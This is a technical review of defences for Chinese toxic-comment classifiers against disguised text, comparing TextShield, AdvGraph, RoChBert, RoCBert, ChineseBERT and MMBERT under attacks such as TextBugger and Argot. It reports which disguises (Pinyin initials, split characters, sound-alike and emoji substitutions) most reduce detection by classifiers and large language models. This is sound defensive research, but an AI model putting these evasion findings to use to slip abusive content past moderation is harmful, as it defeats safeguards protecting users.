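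### What the attacker could not do

The adaptive attack was stronger than most in this field, but the attacker could only query the system and knew nothing about its internal calculations. Li and colleagues leave white-box attacks, which use that knowledge, to future work. TextBugger also changes one word at a time and keeps the best edit at each step, so it can miss edits that work only in combination. Four perturbations in about 40 characters is a reasonable limit for a readable comment, and even with a fifth allowed, the attack's success rate against the complete system stayed below 30%.

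A more serious problem is that the attacker used the same six types of perturbation that had generated the corrector's training data. The corrector had not been trained to undo a seventh type that someone might invent. In a follow-up paper, *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation*, Li, Du and colleagues (2021) argue that correction and adversarial training usually work only on known variants.

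The corrector may also have been trained on the same comments that were attacked in the tests. Half of its 2 million training pairs came from the 20,000 comments in the abuse or pornography data, an average of 50 altered versions of each comment. Li and colleagues do not say whether they excluded the classifiers' test comments. If they did not, the corrector could have memorised some of the originals, and the attack success rates reported with correction would be too low. The real disguised posts came from a separate collection, so the results on those posts are more trustworthy in this respect.

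Even with this advantage, the system had trouble with Pinyin conversions, particularly those with a dot inside a syllable ("zhi zha.ng") or a capital letter ("Zhi zhang"). TextShield works character by character, and 智障 grows from two characters to nine, counting the space, when it is written in Pinyin. The phonetic channel helps little because it converts Chinese characters to Pinyin but leaves Latin letters as they are, so it apparently treats "zhi" as three separate letters instead of matching it to the syllable it has learned for 智. Li and colleagues suggest restoring the standard Pinyin and then converting it back to characters. Lowercasing the text and deleting stray dots would be an easy first step.

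Longer comments were also more vulnerable. The texts that evaded the complete system were longer than those that evaded the undefended classifiers, and often had fewer altered words. Li and colleagues attribute this to the translation model, which performs worse on long texts.

### Teaching the system which characters are alike

The glyph network in TextShield learns only from toxicity labels, so nothing in its training directly rewards it for giving 赌 and 堵 similar embeddings. The 2021 follow-up, a system called AdvGraph, corrects this by working out beforehand which characters people might swap. It links two characters if their Pinyin is the same or differs by one missing letter, and links each character to the ten that look most like it. To judge looks, Li and colleagues trained an image network on 10,000 sets of three characters: a character $x$, a look-alike $x^+$ and a character of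 different shape $x^-$. If $h$ is the network's output, training minimises the sum of:

$$\max\left(0,\ \|h(x) - h(x^+)\|^2 - \|h(x) - h(x^-)\|^2 + \alpha\right)$$

This reaches zero once the look-alike is closer than the other character by a margin $\alpha$. A further step turns the links into an embedding for each character, so characters with similar links have similar embeddings. The classifier combines these with meaning embeddings by intermediate fusion and doesn't use a corrector.

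Li and colleagues tested AdvGraph on spam and film comments. When TextBugger had full query access and could make at most four perturbations, AdvGraph cut the attack's success rate from 70–77% to 39–43%. In the same test, Pycorrector barely lowered the rate for TextCNN on spam, from 76.9% to 76.3%. TextShield's fusion without correction had left success rates of 55–73%. The tasks differ, so this is only a hint that fusion protects better when the system learns similarity directly. AdvGraph lost almost no accuracy on ordinary text.

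TextShield's image network still missed some look-alikes. *RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that the network rated 微 and 徵 as similar, because both have a left, a middle and a right part, but not 微 and 薇. The second pair looks obviously similar to a reader, since 薇 is 微 with an extra component on top. But that component pushes 微 down and makes it smaller, which changes the picture. Comparing flattened pictures pixel by pixel has the same weakness.

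Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the sequences of pen strokes that make up each character, and extended the graph from 3,000 characters to 7,707. They added the graph's embeddings to BERT-type classifiers and trained these partly on altered texts. The complete method lowered attack success rates by up to 59 percentage points, though part of this effect came from the altered training texts. On ordinary text, accuracy on sentiment and topic classification hardly changed. On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, standard BERT's accuracy fell from 71.6% to between 67.3% and 70.3%, depending on which attack had produced the altered training texts. RoCBert instead builds shape and sound into a language model from the start of its training.

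### Disguised Chinese and current language models

Large language models have far more training than TextShield's small networks, but similar perturbations still mislead them. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on about 20,000 toxic sentences with eight kinds of perturbation. With instructions in Chinese, the models detected 72% to 92% of the unaltered sentences but only 39% to 68% of those perturbed with sound-alikes.

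Full Pinyin, which TextShield handled poorly, was among the easier disguises to detect, with detection rates of 60% to 94%. Abbreviating a word to its Pinyin initials was much more effective, reducing GPT-4o's detection rate from 81.3% to 55.7%. Initials keep only part of the sound and none of the shape, so TextShield's channels would probably work poorly on them too.

The same study shows why a test needs harmless posts. After Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on ten examples, its detection rate for split characters rose from 59.0% to 98.1%, but the share of harmless sentences it flagged also rose, from 2.7% to 30.6%. A test on toxic posts alone, like TextShield's test on real disguises, would have missed the second increase. People who checked the model's explanations for split characters found that it had misinterpreted the disguise in 74% of cases.

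More recent models have not solved the problem. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Chinese comments with split characters or with parts replaced by similar symbols from other scripts. Two readers identified 99% of the altered characters correctly, even without context. The models sorted each comment into one of four categories, and only 75.7% of the decisions they got right on the original text stayed right after the alterations. Some wrong decisions also became right, so overall accuracy fell by just 5.0 points. The share of harmful comments the models missed rose by 6.1 points, and the share of other comments they flagged as harmful rose by 4.7 points.

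Wang and colleagues also showed the comments to ten of the models as images, under the same basic instructions. When symbols from other scripts replaced parts of characters, the models kept 80.7% of their correct decisions with images and 76.2% with text. When characters were split, they kept 78.1% with images and 83.6% with text. Combining the two inputs might help, since each worked better on a different disguise, but Wang and colleagues tested them only separately.

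## RoCBert: building the three representations into pretraining

A BERT-type model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to fill in hidden words in a huge amount of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, a developer trains it further on labelled examples of one task, such as detecting abuse. TextShield's small classifiers did not use a pretrained language model. RoCBert, a Chinese-language model that Tencent researchers published in 2022, adds the shape and sound of characters during pretraining and also trains on large amounts of artificially disguised text at that stage.

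### ChineseBERT: the channels without the disguises

*ChineseBERT* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier model that combines the three representations but was not pretrained on disguised text. Its purpose was to model ordinary Chinese better, using the clues to meaning in both the shape and sound of characters. For example, the characters for "river" (河) and "lake" (湖) share a component that means water, and 乐 means "music" when pronounced "yuè" and "happy" when pronounced "lè".

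ChineseBERT gives each character three embeddings. The first is an ordinary character embedding. For the second, the model takes pictures of the character in three fonts, each 24 by 24 pixels, and passes all the pixels through one learned layer. For the third, a program works out the character's Pinyin from the context, including the tone, and a small convolutional network scans the letters two at a time. The model then lays the three embeddings end to end, and a learned matrix $W$ shrinks the result to the size of one:

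$$E = W(E_{\text{char}} \oplus E_{\text{glyph}} \oplus E_{\text{sound}})$$

This is early fusion. Everything after it works as in BERT.

The glyph and phonetic channels both helped on ordinary text. In a test of finding names in sentences, the complete model had an F1 score of 81.7%. It scored 80.1% without the glyph channel, 80.5% without the phonetic channel, and 79.8% without either. Sun and colleagues pretrained all four versions on the same text for the same number of steps, so the comparison is fair.

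But this training doesn't reward the model for treating a disguised sentence like the original. Zhang and colleagues, who built RoChBert, later attacked ChineseBERT and standard BERT with a version of TextBugger that replaces words with look-alikes and sound-alikes. The table gives the attack success rates, first when the attacker could change at most 20% of the characters and then when there was no limit.

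| Task | BERT, limited | ChineseBERT, limited | BERT, unlimited | ChineseBERT, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and hotel reviews | 69.3% | 42.7% | 97.5% | 93.3% |
| Film reviews | 60.2% | 59.4% | 78.8% | 92.2% |
| News topics | 43.2% | 36.2% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 36.0% | 35.3% | 65.8% | 73.8% |

Under the limited attack, ChineseBERT did much better than BERT on one task, somewhat better on another and about the same on the other two. With no limit, it was easier to fool than BERT on three of the four. Some of this is probably chance, since the unlimited attack's success rate on the film reviews ranged from 78.8% to 99.8% across four BERT-type models without either channel. Still, the channels alone did not protect the model reliably.

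### Disguises stacked on disguises

In *RoCBert*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that disguises text in nine ways. Five apply to Chinese characters: replacing them with sound-alikes, look-alikes or synonyms, splitting them, and converting them to Pinyin. The other four also work on Latin letters, digits and punctuation: replacing a character with a similar Unicode symbol, swapping it with its neighbour, deleting it, and inserting a random character next to it.

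The program draws the number of characters to alter from a bell curve centred on 15% of the sentence's length, with a minimum of one. Su and colleagues chose 15% because people had trouble reading sentences with more characters altered. The program then picks the characters at random, favouring those in words that a language model scores as informative.

Finally, it can apply several disguises to the same character. The probability of exactly $k$ steps is:

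$$p(k) = 0.7 \times 0.3^{k-1}$$

Of the chosen characters, 70% are altered once, 21% twice and 9% three or more times. In the paper's example, 科比 (the basketball player Kobe Bryant) becomes "kebi" and then "keb1". TextShield had trouble with double alterations like this.

### Pulling a sentence and its disguise together

During pretraining, RoCBert processes each sentence $s_i$ together with a disguised version $\tilde{s}_i$, and produces a list of numbers for each. A contrastive loss measures whether the two lists are close to each other and far from those of unrelated sentences. For a batch of $N$ sentences, it is:

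$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(s_i, \tilde{s}_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\text{sim}(s_i, s_j)/\tau}}$$

Here "sim" is the cosine similarity between whole sentences, the same measure Eger and colleagues used to compare pictures of characters. Training lowers the loss by moving the disguised version closer to its original and other sentences farther away.

Su and colleagues set the constant $\tau$ to 0.01, which makes the loss very sensitive to small differences in similarity. If one similarity is 0.05 higher than another, its term is $e^{0.05/0.01} = e^5$, or about 148, times as large. The loss therefore stays large unless a disguised insult ends up very near the original.

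RoCBert also learns to fill in hidden characters, as BERT does, and the two losses have equal weight. The model does not have to restore the original spelling. Su and colleagues see this as an advantage over spelling correction, where one wrong character can mislead the classifier.

### How the shapes and sounds get in

The phonetic channel has an embedding for each Latin letter and adds the embeddings of the letters in a character's Pinyin. For 科, it adds the embeddings of "k" and "e". This links a character to its Pinyin spelling, which TextShield's phonetic channel apparently could not do. Adding loses the order of the letters, so the syllables "an" and "na" get the same embedding. Su and colleagues argue that such clashes are rare among the roughly 400 Pinyin syllables, and a network that preserved the order did worse in their tests.

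The glyph channel starts from a 32 by 32 pixel picture of each character. A fixed image-recognition network turns the picture into a list of numbers, which a learned matrix then transforms. Contrastive training adjusts this matrix before the main pretraining, using characters and their look-alikes as matching pairs. For split characters, the training adds the embeddings of the two halves and pulls the sum towards the embedding of the whole. When RoCBert processes a comment, however, the halves still arrive as two separate characters, and the rest of the network has to combine them.

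ChineseBERT mixes its channels before the first layer. RoCBert instead lets the ordinary character embeddings pass through part of the network and inserts the other two channels at one early layer. If $H$ is the network's current list for a character, $P$ its phonetic embedding and $G$ its glyph embedding, the new list is a weighted average:

$$H' = \frac{w_1 H + w_2 P + w_3 G}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3}$$

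The network computes $w_2$ from $H$ and $P$, and $w_3$ from $H$ and $G$, using matrices it learns in training. $H$ already reflects the neighbouring characters, so the network can in principle give more weight to a character's sound or shape when the character makes no sense in its context.

All this takes a lot of computing. Su and colleagues pretrained RoCBert on two terabytes of text with 64 graphics processors.

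### Accuracy under attack

Su and colleagues fine-tuned RoCBert and several other models on ordinary text, then attacked them in three ways. The first attack was their own disguising program, which they had also used in pretraining RoCBert. The second, TextFooler, replaces important words with others of similar meaning. The third, from *Argot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), queries the classifier to choose which words to change, as TextBugger does, and then tries changes suited to Chinese. Each attack could alter at most 20% of a text. The table gives the models' accuracy in classifying product and hotel reviews as positive or negative.

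| Test text | BERT | ChineseBERT | RoCBert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.16% | 91.01% | 91.45% |
| Own program | 58.57% | 60.07% | 81.62% |
| TextFooler | 62.29% | 65.73% | 83.11% |
| Argot | 46.65% | 47.78% | 68.40% |

RoCBert lost no accuracy on clean text. Under Argot, it lost about 25% of its correct answers, compared with 47% for ChineseBERT and 49% for BERT. ChineseBERT was barely better than BERT, although it has both extra channels. A 48-layer RoCBert scored 69.40% under Argot, only 1 point more than the 12-layer version in the table.

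Reviews were RoCBert's best case. The next table gives accuracy under Argot on all five tasks.

| Task | BERT | ChineseBERT | RoCBert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 46.65% | 47.78% | 68.40% |
| News titles | 40.18% | 50.27% | 52.21% |
| Matching questions | 51.24% | 52.41% | 62.16% |
| Keywords of research papers | 52.40% | 53.79% | 63.07% |
| Sentence pairs | 45.52% | 47.15% | 55.17% |

On four tasks, ChineseBERT beat BERT by less than 2 points, and RoCBert beat ChineseBERT by 8 to 21 points. On news titles, RoCBert led ChineseBERT by only 2 points.

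Su and colleagues describe these as tests on unknown attacks, since RoCBert had not trained on Argot's output. But Argot's five kinds of edit (synonyms, reordered characters, split characters, look-alikes and sound-alikes) all have close counterparts in the program that disguised RoCBert's pretraining text, and both use the same open-source dictionary of character parts. Argot's method of choosing where to edit was new to RoCBert, but the results provide little evidence of how it would handle new kinds of disguise.

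### Which part made the difference

To separate the causes, Su and colleagues pretrained smaller-scale versions of RoCBert on a million texts each and tested them on news titles. The scores are lower than in the tables above because these versions had less pretraining.

| Version | Clean | Argot | Change under Argot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.38% | 44.59% | |
| Without the glyph channel | 53.35% | 41.86% | −2.73 |
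| Without the phonetic channel | 54.71% | 42.08% | −2.51 |
| Glyph channel without its own training | 53.29% | 40.08% | −4.51 |
| Latin letters grouped into pieces | 55.40% | 35.67% | −8.92 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 54.63% | 33.75% | −10.84 |

Removing the contrastive loss did about four times as much damage as removing either channel, so most of RoCBert's robustness seems to come from its training rather than its extra inputs. The disguised sentences matter more than the contrastive method. When Su and colleagues replaced them with SimCSE, which compares two slightly different passes of the same unaltered sentence through the network, contrastive training rarely helped against the attacks.

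The tokeniser had the second-largest effect. The complete version takes Latin letters one at a time. Grouping them into common pieces, as many tokenisers do, lowered accuracy on perturbed text by almost 9 points, probably because one changed letter breaks up the pieces of a Pinyin word. Grouping made no difference on clean text, so testing only on clean text would have missed this effect.

Adding the glyph channel without its separate training on look-alikes lowered accuracy from 41.86% to 40.08%.

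Su and colleagues never removed both channels at once, so the ablation does not measure their combined contribution. If the drops from removing each channel added up, the two together would contribute 5.2 points, half as much as the contrastive loss. They could contribute more if each partly compensates for the absence of the other.

### Where in the network to join the channels

Su and colleagues also used these smaller-scale versions to compare ways of joining the channels. In the "two-step" method, a separate network sets the weights before the main network starts.

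| Method | Clean | Argot |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted at layer 0 | 55.10% | 44.27% |
| Inserted at layer 1 (RoCBert's method) | 55.38% | 44.59% |
| Inserted at layer 4 | 54.63% | 44.33% |
| Inserted at layer 7 | 54.43% | 44.08% |
| Inserted at layer 10 | 54.25% | 43.56% |
| Laid end to end at the input (ChineseBERT's method) | 55.13% | 43.84% |
| Added together at the input | 54.63% | 43.27% |
| Two-step | 55.09% | 42.67% |

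Inserting at layer 1 worked best, and accuracy under attack declined slowly as the insertion point moved to higher layers. Su and colleagues suggest that at layer 0 the network has no context for choosing the weights, while near the top too few layers remain to use the new information.

These explanations are reasonable, but the differences are small. Insertion at layer 1 beat ChineseBERT's method by 0.75 points and simple addition by 1.32. The public test set has about 10,000 titles, so each score has a standard error of about half a point, or more if the attack covered only some of them. Su and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. Under their own disguising program, the lead over ChineseBERT's method shrank to 0.09 points.

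The released model doesn't use layer insertion. Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, lists RoCBert with a setting called "concat_input" switched on. According to Hugging Face's *RoCBert* page, this setting joins the three embeddings end to end at the input, as in ChineseBERT. The training code from Su and colleagues supports both methods. People who download RoCBert therefore get a model trained on disguised text but with a simpler form of fusion, which on this evidence makes little difference to performance.

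### Disguises that people wrote themselves

To test the models on real disguised text, Su and colleagues labelled 50,000 messages from a popular Chinese chat platform. They found 2,000 toxic messages, including junk advertising and pornography as well as abuse, and about 90% of these contained disguised text. They added 2,000 randomly chosen harmless messages and fine-tuned every model on 80% of the combined set.

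| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.11% | 87.12% | 81.35% | 84.13% |
| ChineseBERT | 85.52% | 87.29% | 81.36% | 84.22% |
| Ernie-gram | 85.94% | 87.43% | 81.38% | 84.29% |
| RoCBert | 87.10% | 89.26% | 83.14% | 86.42% |

RoCBert came first, but by much less than under Argot. It beat the best rival, a Chinese language model called Ernie-gram, by 1.16 percentage points in accuracy. The test set has about 400 messages, so the lead is roughly five messages and could easily be chance. The published F1 score also looks slightly too high, since RoCBert's precision and recall imply 86.1%.

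Su and colleagues attribute the small gap to the fine-tuning data, which gave every model plenty of human-made disguises to learn from. A moderation team that already has a few thousand labelled examples of current disguises may therefore gain little from RoCBert. It should be more useful against disguises that are missing from the labelled data but resemble those in its pretraining.

The harmless messages were a random sample, so presumably few of them were disguised. A program that flagged every disguised message, regardless of meaning, would then have caught 90% of the toxic messages and flagged few harmless ones. RoCBert caught 83% of the toxic messages. As with TextShield's test on real posts, the data cannot show how often the model would flag harmless wordplay.

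### A second laboratory finds a smaller lead

In *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration*, Xiong, Qing and colleagues (2024) ran Argot against RoCBert and two ordinary Chinese models, BERT-wwm and MacBERT. The table shows their scores beside those Su and colleagues had published.

| Model | News titles, Su | News titles, Xiong | Questions, Su | Questions, Xiong |
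|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-wwm | 40.76 | 49.63 | 51.05 | 59.43 |
| MacBERT | 41.94 | 51.54 | 50.78 | 61.50 |
| RoCBert | 52.21 | 51.83 | 62.16 | 62.07 |

RoCBert's scores barely changed from those in the RoCBert paper, while the models it was compared with scored 8 to 11 points higher. RoCBert's lead over MacBERT on news titles shrank from 10.3 points to 0.3. On the same task, both BERT-wwm and RoCBert scored 4.4 points lower under the Argot attack than on clean text, so RoCBert's remaining lead over BERT-wwm was already present on clean text.

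The two tests differ in metric, as Su and colleagues report accuracy and Xiong and colleagues report macro F1. The second attack may also have been weaker, because RoCBert's score fell less from its clean level than in the first test. RoCBert did hold up better than BERT-wwm against a simpler attack that swapped characters for look-alikes, sound-alikes or Pinyin, losing 1.3 points to BERT-wwm's 3.4. Still, the large leads in the RoCBert paper depend on low scores for its rivals that a second group did not reproduce. The same doubt applies to ChineseBERT's good result on news titles. Its 50.27% was well above MacBERT's 41.94%, but MacBERT later scored 51.54%.

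Xiong and colleagues also propose CHANGE, a method that needs less computation and does not change the model's embeddings. It finds the characters that seem least likely in their context, looks up which characters they might have replaced, and appends these candidates to the text. If someone writes 薇 in place of 微, the first character of WeChat's Chinese name, the model receives 微 as a possible original. The method requires about ten hours of extra pretraining on eight graphics processors.

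On a set of real messages about the same size as RoCBert's, BERT-wwm had an F1 score of 82.76% and RoCBert 85.94%. CHANGE raised BERT-wwm to 85.93% and RoCBert to 87.61%. A list of likely substitutions thus improved an ordinary model about as much as RoCBert's whole design did, at least on this small test set.

### RoChBert: adding shape and sound during fine-tuning

RoChBert is a separate system from RoCBert, despite the nearly identical name. It adds Zhang and colleagues' graph of look-alikes and sound-alikes to an existing BERT-type model, without new pretraining.

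RoChBert adds the characters' graph embeddings after BERT's last layer. BERT first processes the text as usual and produces a list of numbers for each character. Separately, a small Transformer layer condenses the graph embeddings into one list that summarises the whole text. RoChBert attaches a copy of this summary to BERT's output at every position, and another Transformer layer mixes the two. BERT's own layers therefore process the disguised text without information about shape or sound, whereas RoCBert's later layers have both.

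RoChBert's fine-tuning data includes texts that an attack such as TextBugger has altered. Ordinary adversarial training keeps only the final version of each text, the one that fools the classifier. RoChBert also keeps the intermediate versions, which the classifier still labeled correctly but with falling confidence, so each successful attack yields several training examples.

Zhang and colleagues highlight a 59-point fall in attack success, which comes from one model on film reviews. TextBugger's unlimited success rate against that model fell from 99.8% to 40.4% and its limited rate from 69.3% to 30.0%, while clean accuracy stayed at 93.3%. The unlimited rate fell further against another model on news topics, from 81.2% to 5.5%. Across four models and four tasks, the limited rate fell by 12 to 43 points. In each case the attacker could query the defended model.

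The ablation, again on film reviews, used standard BERT:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Limited attack | Unlimited attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 93.02% | 60.2% | 78.8% |
| With the graph | 93.05% | 50.3% | 71.5% |
| With altered training texts | 93.85% | 48.0% | 68.0% |
| With both, simply joined | 94.15% | 19.4% | 73.2% |
| Complete, with the mixing layers | 92.75% | 29.2% | 36.4% |

The graph and the altered texts each lowered the limited rate by 10 to 12 points on their own. Together they lowered it by 41 points, far more than the sum of their separate effects.

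Zhang and colleagues credit the mixing layers with the best overall result because they halved the success rate of the unlimited attack. But the simple join did better against the limited attack and on clean text. Successful unlimited attacks on the simple join changed 41% of the characters on average, and many readers would struggle to read a comment altered that much. The limited attack's success rate is therefore probably the better guide for moderation, and by that measure the mixing layers made the model less robust.

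Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the defence worked against a different attack. They trained BERT on texts altered by TextBugger, then attacked it with PWWS. On film reviews, the limited rate was 27.3%, compared with 61.1% for undefended BERT. However, the two attacks differed only in how they chose words, since both used look-alikes and sound-alikes as replacements.

The tests left out split characters and inserted symbols, which Zhang and colleagues expect simple rules to filter out. The tests also left out Pinyin, and the graph has no embeddings for Latin letters. Yet insertions and Pinyin conversions were the two most common disguises in TextShield's real posts.

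## MMBERT: speech and image encoders weighted by a router

TextShield, ChineseBERT and RoCBert represent sound through Pinyin, while *MMBERT* (Xue, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses audio. A program reads each Chinese comment aloud, and MMBERT passes the recording through a speech-recognition network, then combines the result with the text and pictures of its characters. On a benchmark of disguised posts, MMBERT reached 94.3% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for BERT.

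### From one comment to three sequences

MMBERT turns each comment into three sequences of embeddings:

- For text, it uses BERT's own embeddings, usually one per Chinese character.
- For speech, a text-to-speech program called Kokoro generates a recording. The first half of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, then turns the recording into a sequence of lists of numbers.
- For images, a program draws each token in an ordinary font. A Chinese version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, turns each drawing into a list of numbers.

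Small networks called aligners convert the speech and image lists into the format of BERT's embeddings. MMBERT then places the three sequences one after another:

$$X_0 = [T_1, \ldots, T_n;\ S_1, \ldots, S_m;\ V_1, \ldots, V_k]$$

MMBERT keeps the three embeddings of a character at separate positions in a longer sequence, whereas ChineseBERT combines them into one. This lets MMBERT's attention layers relate any character to any stretch of speech or any picture.

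Audio may not be better than Pinyin. Text-to-speech programs generally work out the pronunciation before they generate sound, so the recording should contain little that Pinyin lacks. Whisper could still help with near-homophones, because it has learned from real speech which sounds are similar. Xue and colleagues did not test the same model with Pinyin in place of speech.

The image channel draws characters one at a time, so split characters probably remain a problem, as they were for TextShield. The channel may do better with emoji. BERT's Chinese vocabulary contains few of them, but CLIP was trained on captioned pictures and may recognise 🐶 as a dog.

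### How the router weights the experts

Each of BERT's 12 layers has an attention step, which mixes information between positions, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes the result. MMBERT replaces each feed-forward network with three, known as experts: one for text ($E_T$), one for speech ($E_S$) and one for images ($E_V$). A router, which is a single learned layer $f$, scores the experts according to the current representation $x$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the layer's output is the weighted sum:

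$$P_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{f_T(x)} + e^{f_S(x)} + e^{f_V(x)}}, \qquad \text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \in \{T, S, V\}} P_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

For example, if the router scores text 1, speech 2 and images 0, the weights are 24%, 67% and 9%. The formula uses all three experts every time, whereas many mixture-of-experts models run only the highest-scoring experts to save computation.

The gate in Nanjundappa and Naganna's English system also computes weights from the input, but only once per text, and it applies them to the finished outputs of two channels. MMBERT computes new weights in every layer and applies them to experts. All three experts receive the same $x$, in which the attention step has already mixed text, speech and images. A high weight for the speech expert therefore means that a network trained on speech contributes most to the layer's output, but not necessarily that the recording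 has more influence on the classification.

### Three stages of training

Xue and colleagues found that inserting experts into BERT directly made training unstable, so they built the model up in stages:

1. They trained the aligners to bring the speech and image embeddings close to BERT's representation of the same text. For a disguised text, the target was BERT's representation of the undisguised original.
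2. They trained the text, speech and image experts separately to detect hate speech. All three shared a classification layer that had first learned from text, which encouraged the speech and image experts to produce similar representations.
3. They copied the experts into one model, added the router, and trained the combination on labelled posts.

The first stage resembles RoCBert's contrastive pretraining, which did more for that model's robustness than either extra channel.

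The last stage includes a penalty for using the experts unevenly. If $p_i$ is the share of texts that the router assigns to expert $i$ and $\bar{P}_i$ is the expert's average weight, the penalty for three experts is:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = 3 \sum_i p_i \bar{P}_i$$

Using the three experts equally gives a penalty of $3 \times 3 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} = 1$, while relying on a single expert gives 3. Xue and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.01 before adding it to the classification loss. The penalty discourages the router from relying on the text expert for every input, but does not train it to match each type of perturbation with the most suitable expert.

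Skipping either of the first two stages lowered accuracy on the validation data, and skipping both lowered it most. However, skipping the first stage removes both the conversion of speech and images into BERT's format and the pairing of disguised texts with their originals, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### The ToxiCloakCN benchmark

The disguised posts come from *ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which started from ToxiCN, a collection of 12,011 labelled posts from Chinese sites such as the forum Tieba. Xiao, Hu and colleagues selected 2,293 offensive posts that contained a word from a list of offensive terms, and 2,289 inoffensive posts, preferring those that did too. A word list therefore cannot easily separate the two groups, although it could in SWE2's data.

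A program then made two disguised versions of each post:

- The sound-alike version replaces every listed word with a homophone, then does the same to 30% of the characters at random. For example, 太贱 ("too mean") becomes 肽键 ("peptide bond"), which is also pronounced "tai jian".
- The emoji version replaces every listed word with emoji, then replaces 30% of the remaining words. The slang term 舔狗 (literally "licking dog", someone who grovels for affection) becomes 👅🐶. If no emoji has the right meaning, the program chooses one by sound. It writes 死吧 ("die") as ④🎱, because "four" and "eight" are pronounced "si" and "ba".

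Xue and colleagues call the emoji version code-mixing.

The inoffensive posts receive the same disguises, so a classifier cannot score well by flagging every odd spelling. The tests of TextShield and RoCBert on real disguised posts lacked this safeguard. However, a program generated these disguises, and Xiao and colleagues did not measure how many of the disguised posts people could understand. They chose the 30% rate as a compromise because higher rates made sentences unintelligible.

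Language models of the time did worse on both versions. With instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.796 on the original posts, 0.638 on sound-alikes and 0.660 on emoji. Xiao and colleagues also tried adding the Pinyin of each post to the prompt, a simple way to give the model phonetic information. Across four models and two instruction languages, this raised the score on sound-alikes in four cases and lowered it in the other four. Phonetic information therefore does not reliably help a model that has not learned to use it.

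Scores from different papers may not be comparable because the benchmark's description changed. In their preprint, Xiao and colleagues replaced 30% of characters without first replacing every offensive word, and GPT-4o scored 0.727 on sound-alikes. Xue and colleagues cite the preprint but do not say which version of the data they used.

### Accuracy on ordinary and disguised posts

Xue and colleagues used ToxiCN, ToxiCloakCN and COLD, which is a larger set of ordinary Chinese comments. They split each dataset into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The table gives the accuracy of the models they fine-tuned.

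| Model | ToxiCN (ordinary) | COLD (ordinary) | ToxiCloakCN (disguised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 81.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.8% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| BERT | 87.8% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| RoBERTa | 88.8% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| ChineseBERT | 90.8% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| MMBERT | 93.3% | 84.2% | 94.3% |

By these figures, the extra channels do not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. MMBERT is the most accurate model on all three datasets, and its lead over ChineseBERT grows from 2.5 points on ToxiCN to 8.0 on the disguised posts. ToxiCloakCN has equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive posts, so MMBERT's 94.3% accuracy means it wrongly flagged at most 11.4% of the inoffensive posts, the figure if all its errors were false alarms.

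MMBERT is surprisingly more accurate on disguised posts than on ordinary ones. Even if the speech and image channels undid every disguise perfectly, they would only restore the accuracy on the original posts. The disguised posts in ToxiCloakCN come from a selected part of ToxiCN, which might be easier to classify. Testing MMBERT on the undisguised versions of the same 4,582 posts would have shown whether this explains the result, but Xue and colleagues did not publish that test.

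They also tried six language models with prompts instead of fine-tuning. GPT-4o classified 64.5% of the disguised posts correctly when the prompt contained only undisguised examples, 66.9% when it also contained disguised ones, and 71.5% when it also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The best result was 72.3%, from Qwen2.5-72B.

This comparison favours MMBERT for reasons unrelated to its channels. MMBERT was trained on thousands of posts from the benchmark, and fine-tuning alone raised Qwen2.5-7B from 68.1%, its best result with prompts, to 82.1%. The prompt also defined hate speech as an attack on a group because of a trait such as race or religion, but the benchmark's labels cover offensive language more broadly. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

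### How much speech and images add

In the conference version of the paper, Xue, Dou and colleagues (2026) report accuracy with some of the channels removed:

| Channels | ToxiCN | COLD | ToxiCloakCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 88.2% | 82.1% | 85.3% |
| Text and images | 88.9% | 82.7% | 87.7% |
| Text and speech | 90.1% | 83.1% | 91.2% |
| All three | 93.3% | 84.2% | 94.3% |

Adding speech to text gains 5.9 points on the disguised posts, while adding images gains 2.4, and the smaller gain could be chance on a test set of this size. Speech has an advantage here because one version of the benchmark consists entirely of sound-alikes. For example, 肽键 and 太贱 sound almost the same when read aloud. The benchmark contains no split characters or look-alikes, on which images might do better than speech.

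The text-only version of MMBERT scored 85.3%, 4.7 points above ordinary BERT. About a third of MMBERT's 13.7-point lead over BERT on disguised posts therefore comes from something other than speech and images. It could come from the extra experts or from differences in training, but Xue and colleagues do not explain it.

The other 9.0 points come from the speech and image channels together with their first training stage, in which they learned to match disguised posts to the originals. No text-only model had this training. A fair comparison would also train BERT to give a disguised post the same representation as its original. *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) did something close to this by training BERT and other text-only models on ordinary sentences together with sound-alike versions.

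RoCBert, with its disguised pretraining text, would have been a more demanding rival than ChineseBERT, but Xue and colleagues did not include it.

### How the weights shift with the disguise

Xue and colleagues averaged the router's weights over posts with each kind of disguise. On undisguised posts, the text expert had the most weight, especially in the middle layers. On posts with sound-alikes, the speech expert gained weight in the early and middle layers, while the text expert's weight stayed about the same. On posts with emoji, the image expert dominated most layers and the speech expert lost weight.

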